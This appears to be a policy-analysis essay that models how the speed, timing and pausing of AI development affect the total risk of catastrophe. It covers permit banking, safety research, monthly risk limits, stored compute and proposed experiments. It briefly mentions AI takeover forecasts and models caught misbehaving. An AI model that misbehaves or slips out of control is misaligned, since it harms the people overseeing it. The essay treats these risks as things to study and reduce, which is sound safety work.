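Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the problem that if the current level of technology carries any constant risk, staying at that level forever makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough that its total over all future time is finite.

Suppose the hazard depends only on the technology level A. Adding it up by level instead of by date gives

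total hazard = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard at that level and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through it. A faster passage lowers the total. For example, if the yearly hazard is 1%, 2% and 3% at three successive levels and zero at the fourth, spending a year at each dangerous level gives a 5.9% chance of catastrophe. Two years at each gives 11.4%, and six months gives 3.0%.

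Borrowing speeds up growth now but slows it later, because companies have to repay the permits, so this isn't clearly a case for borrowing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the effect of such a change ambiguous even in their simplest model. Borrowing helps if it carries the world past dangerous levels to a safer one, but does harm if the world then stays at a more dangerous level, as in the third row of the table.

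They also let society choose how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety, and the hazard can rise and then fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the same idea in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous but may reduce the number of dangerous years.

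For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, speed doesn't directly affect the total hazard, as in the first row of the table. The second row applies when ζ is 2. At an intermediate value of 1.2, four steps in one year carry a hazard of 5.3%, so bunching the steps is worse than even growth, but not by much.

Even if ζ is above 1, stopping growth isn't the safest choice in their model. According to a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the growth rate with the least risk may then be finite but stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". According to that version's abstract, this rate "may easily be high".

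They conclude that anyone who accepts three assumptions should prefer faster AI development, even if they care only about reducing the total risk. The assumptions are that AI will soon speed up technology across the board, that the hazard either depends mainly on the state of technology or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of technological progress, and that policymakers will balance consumption against safety optimally.

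The assumption about policymakers is the weakest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves with time, whatever the level of technology. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede in the 2024 abstract that "sufficiently extreme policy failures" can make acceleration dangerous. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether companies racing one another count as such a failure.

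The result also concerns technology as a whole. They note that it does not apply to a targeted slowing of some sectors of AI development. A permit scheme for the most dangerous training runs could be a slowing of this kind.

### Safety knowledge and other risks

Two changes to the four-step example show how much the result depends on what else happens in the meantime. In the first, safety research lowers every AI hazard by a quarter each year. In the second, there is no such progress, but war, pandemics and other threats carry a hazard of 1% a year, and each capability step removes a quarter of it.

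| Change | Danger from AI | One step a year | All in year four | All in year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge grows | Steps | 2.7% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| | Speed | 2.7% | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| | Level | 5.7% | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| AI lowers other risks | Steps | 5.4% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| | Speed | 5.4% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| | Level | 11.0% | 6.9% | 15.1% |

When the danger comes from each step of AI growth, improving safety knowledge makes banking attractive, because companies take the risky steps later, when each is less likely to cause harm. When the danger comes from speed, steady growth is still best. Banking bunches growth together, and the hazard, which rises with the square of speed, would have to fall much further than it does in three years to make up for that.

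These figures assume that researchers learn at the same rate whatever systems exist. If they can learn only from systems that companies have already built, they learn nothing while the level stays at zero. For step danger, saving all the permits then gives 3.9%, while growing evenly still gives 2.7%. Banking would therefore be the wrong choice here, although safety knowledge seemed to favour it.

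Gaining safety knowledge depends on research effort as well as time. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models an AI company that moves compute from customers to safety research while leaving every capability date unchanged. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. For the same loss of services to customers, the best rule tested that could also slow capability research gives a result within one percentage point of this. These results depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

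Borrowing is the best choice only under the second change, and only when the danger comes from steps. In that case, the world takes the same number of risky steps whenever it takes them, so it gains by getting AI's protection early. When the danger comes from the level, borrowing helps only if each step removes more risk than it adds.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares the timing decision to a patient's choice of when to have risky surgery. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die of the disease first. Bostrom cites Binder's (2021) rule of waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard.

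Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of catastrophe and safety research halves that chance every five years. At first, the probability that a launch would be safe grows by about 3.5% a year. If other threats carry an extinction risk of 0.5% a year, the overall chance of surviving until launch and launching safely is highest after a delay of almost 13 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 3.5%. If the risk from other threats is 2.5% a year, the best delay is only about two years.

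The higher figure is roughly what people now alive face if ordinary deaths count and they have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom initially assumes. Bostrom deliberately takes their point of view and leaves the interests of future generations for other work. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is therefore about whose deaths to count, and more research on AI won't settle that question.

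In Bostrom's models, an early launch is better when safety progress is either very fast, so a long wait is unnecessary, or very slow, so a long wait gains little. For many model settings, the best plan is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This works if researchers learn most from the finished system and can hold it safely while they study it. If the system is dangerous as soon as it exists, even inside the company, the pause happens while AI capability is at its most dangerous level.

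### Slowing early or late

AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing down late in AI development, because moving too fast is riskier then and the smarter AI systems available by then can do more with the extra time. This includes work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. It criticises its own proposal for a fixed cap on research compute because most of the time gained comes while AI capabilities are still relatively low. Requiring companies to do AI research with older models would instead allow faster progress early and slower progress later.

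Gan built a numerical scenario from the organisation's judgments. AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Capability passes the halfway point only in the last three months, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in those months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 at the end. (Gan's hazards are continuous rates, which can exceed 1; a total hazard of H means a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).)

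A year's pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the total hazard, since early models are fairly harmless, and the safety research done in that year cuts all later hazard by 64%, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls to 40%. That 40% is AI Futures Project's own guess, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match it, so the scenario isn't evidence for it.

The risk is very different for a late pause. Gan assumes that half the hazard at full speed comes from the existing model and half from further steps. Pausing just before the end would leave a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe. If all the hazard came from steps, the same pause would be harmless.

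AI Futures Project's advice to slow down late therefore makes sense only if the danger comes mostly from steps or speed, or if companies can switch off their most capable systems while they wait. The group does want companies to withdraw a model they catch misbehaving. But one of the main reasons for waiting until late is that AI can then help with safety research, and it can't help much while it is switched off.

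AI Futures Project's monthly limit on existential risk is meant to slow companies when the risk is high and leave them alone when it is low. Its example of 1% per company is an average, and the project would set the monthly maximum higher because early months would carry less risk than late ones. In Gan's scenario, a limit that delays development by a year is about 1.6% a month per company, or 0.049 a month for three companies together. Full-speed development first exceeds that limit in the fourteenth month.

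A limit designed to bind only in the late months allows far more risk in the early months than companies need. That surplus counts against letting them save unused risk for later, even though saving seems reasonable because a unit of risk adds as much to the total whether a company runs it in March or in October.

In Gan's scenario, the monthly limit adds up to a hazard of 1.48 over 30 months (the 18-month climb plus a year's delay), while the whole climb at full speed adds up to 1.39. If companies could save their unused risk allowance, they could do almost nothing for a year, then climb at full speed and still comply, even if they had learned nothing about safety. A monthly limit works only if the unused allowance expires or the regulator issues a much smaller total.

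The scenario's 75% is also contested. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Using lower figures reduces both the hazards and the matching limit, so the problem with saving remains.

### Compute stored during a pause

During a pause in capability, companies might keep building data centres, and the chips would still be there when the pause ended.

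In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes the danger of stored compute under Plan A, the strategy in *AI 2040*. As he reads the plan, governments hold back software from about 2030 while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

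These figures depend heavily on how much compute speeds up research. The fivefold estimate means research speed grows roughly as compute to the power 0.7. Gan assumes a power of 0.5 for research in general, which would give speed-ups of 10 and 100 instead.

Algorithms can accumulate too. Under the plan, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden algorithms almost at once. Davidson expects the stored compute and software to make the pause less stable, because a government that fears a rival's secret explosion has a reason to start its own first.

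How much this matters depends on the risk without a pause. Suppose that risk is 10%, a pause that holds lowers it to 2%, and one that collapses raises it to 40%. The pause is worth having only if its chance of collapse is below 21%. If the risk without a pause is instead 75%, a collapse raises it to 90%, and a pause that holds still lowers it to 2%, the pause is worth having as long as its chance of collapse is below 83%. Davidson gives the extreme case, in which extinction is already 99% likely and a faster explosion can't make things much worse.

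However, speed may not be the main source of the risk. An explosion in 2033 would start after three more years of alignment research, and what researchers know at the start may matter more than how fast the explosion then proceeds. The people and AI systems involved would also have some control over the explosion, so it wouldn't have to run at the highest possible speed.

The effects of speed and safety research can be compared roughly. If the hazard grows with the square of speed, an explosion that covers the same growth 25 times as fast has 25 times the total hazard. In Gan's scenario, safety research at its usual share of compute removes 8.3% of later hazard each month, so three years of it would cut the hazard about 22-fold and almost cancel the effect of speed. If the hazard instead grows with speed to the power of 1.2, the faster explosion only doubles the total hazard, and eight months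 of research would offset that. By 2040, research would reduce the hazard by much more than speed increased it in both cases, provided it kept up that pace for ten years and lessons from weaker systems still applied to much stronger ones, neither of which is safe to assume.

Stored compute can also be used for safety. In Gan's model, a company whose compute quadruples during a year's pause can then follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. But if the company still puts half its compute into capability research, progress after the pause is twice as fast. So stored compute can lower or raise the risk, depending on whether the rules stay in force.

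AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem, and *AI 2040* proposes mutually assured compute destruction as an answer. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each could destroy the other's data centres if it detected cheating. Davidson doubts that either would do so. Detection might take days, which could be too long, and a government that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own data centres. AI Futures Project thinks a purely domestic slowdown needs such measures less, because it would probably last only about a year.

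Davidson leans towards the reverse plan, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. If that proved too dangerous, they could add chips later, whereas they would hate to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that a large model reasoning in readable text is probably easier to oversee than a smaller one that gets its ability from more opaque methods. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the scenario proposed a similar plan and guessed that tight limits on compute supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

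### What evidence would separate the views

When AI grows steadily, observers can't tell whether the danger comes from its level or from each step up. If AI rises one level a year and the yearly hazard is 1% times the level, the hazards in the first four years are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Steps that each carry more risk than the last could produce the same yearly hazards. The two explanations imply different hazards only when growth stops or several steps come close together. During a year's pause at level two, the hazard would be 2% if it came from the level and zero if it came from steps.

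Catastrophes are too rare for a direct test, but lesser failures might provide some evidence. Auditors could record when serious incidents happen over a model's life. If most occur during training and the first weeks of use, then become rare without new safeguards, that would suggest harm depends on steps, whereas a steady rate per month of similar use would suggest it depends on the level. Even a clear pattern would be only indirect evidence, because these incidents may have different causes from a loss of control.

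To test whether harm depends on speed, auditors would compare similar capability gains that companies made at different rates. More failures per step in the faster cases would suggest a ζ above 1. Faster companies may also be less careful, so a better test would have the same company use the same safety procedures on two schedules. The trial slowdowns that AI Futures Project recommends could provide some of this evidence if regulators recorded incidents as well as capabilities.

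Safety knowledge may be the easiest to study. A company could freeze a model for six months, measure how far researchers reduce its failures, and then apply the same methods to its successor. If the improvements carry over, slowing down early is valuable even though researchers spend the extra time on weaker systems. Otherwise, it helps little, and the case for waiting to slow down until better models exist is stronger. Varying the researchers' compute as well would show how much of the progress depends on time and how much could come from more compute.

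For stored compute, the crucial number is how much faster AI research goes with ten times the chips. Companies could estimate it by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing how quickly they find better algorithms. AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold speedup, while Gan's square-root assumption gives about threefold. These are close enough that small experiments might not distinguish them, but by 2040, after a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the predicted speedups would differ by a factor of six.
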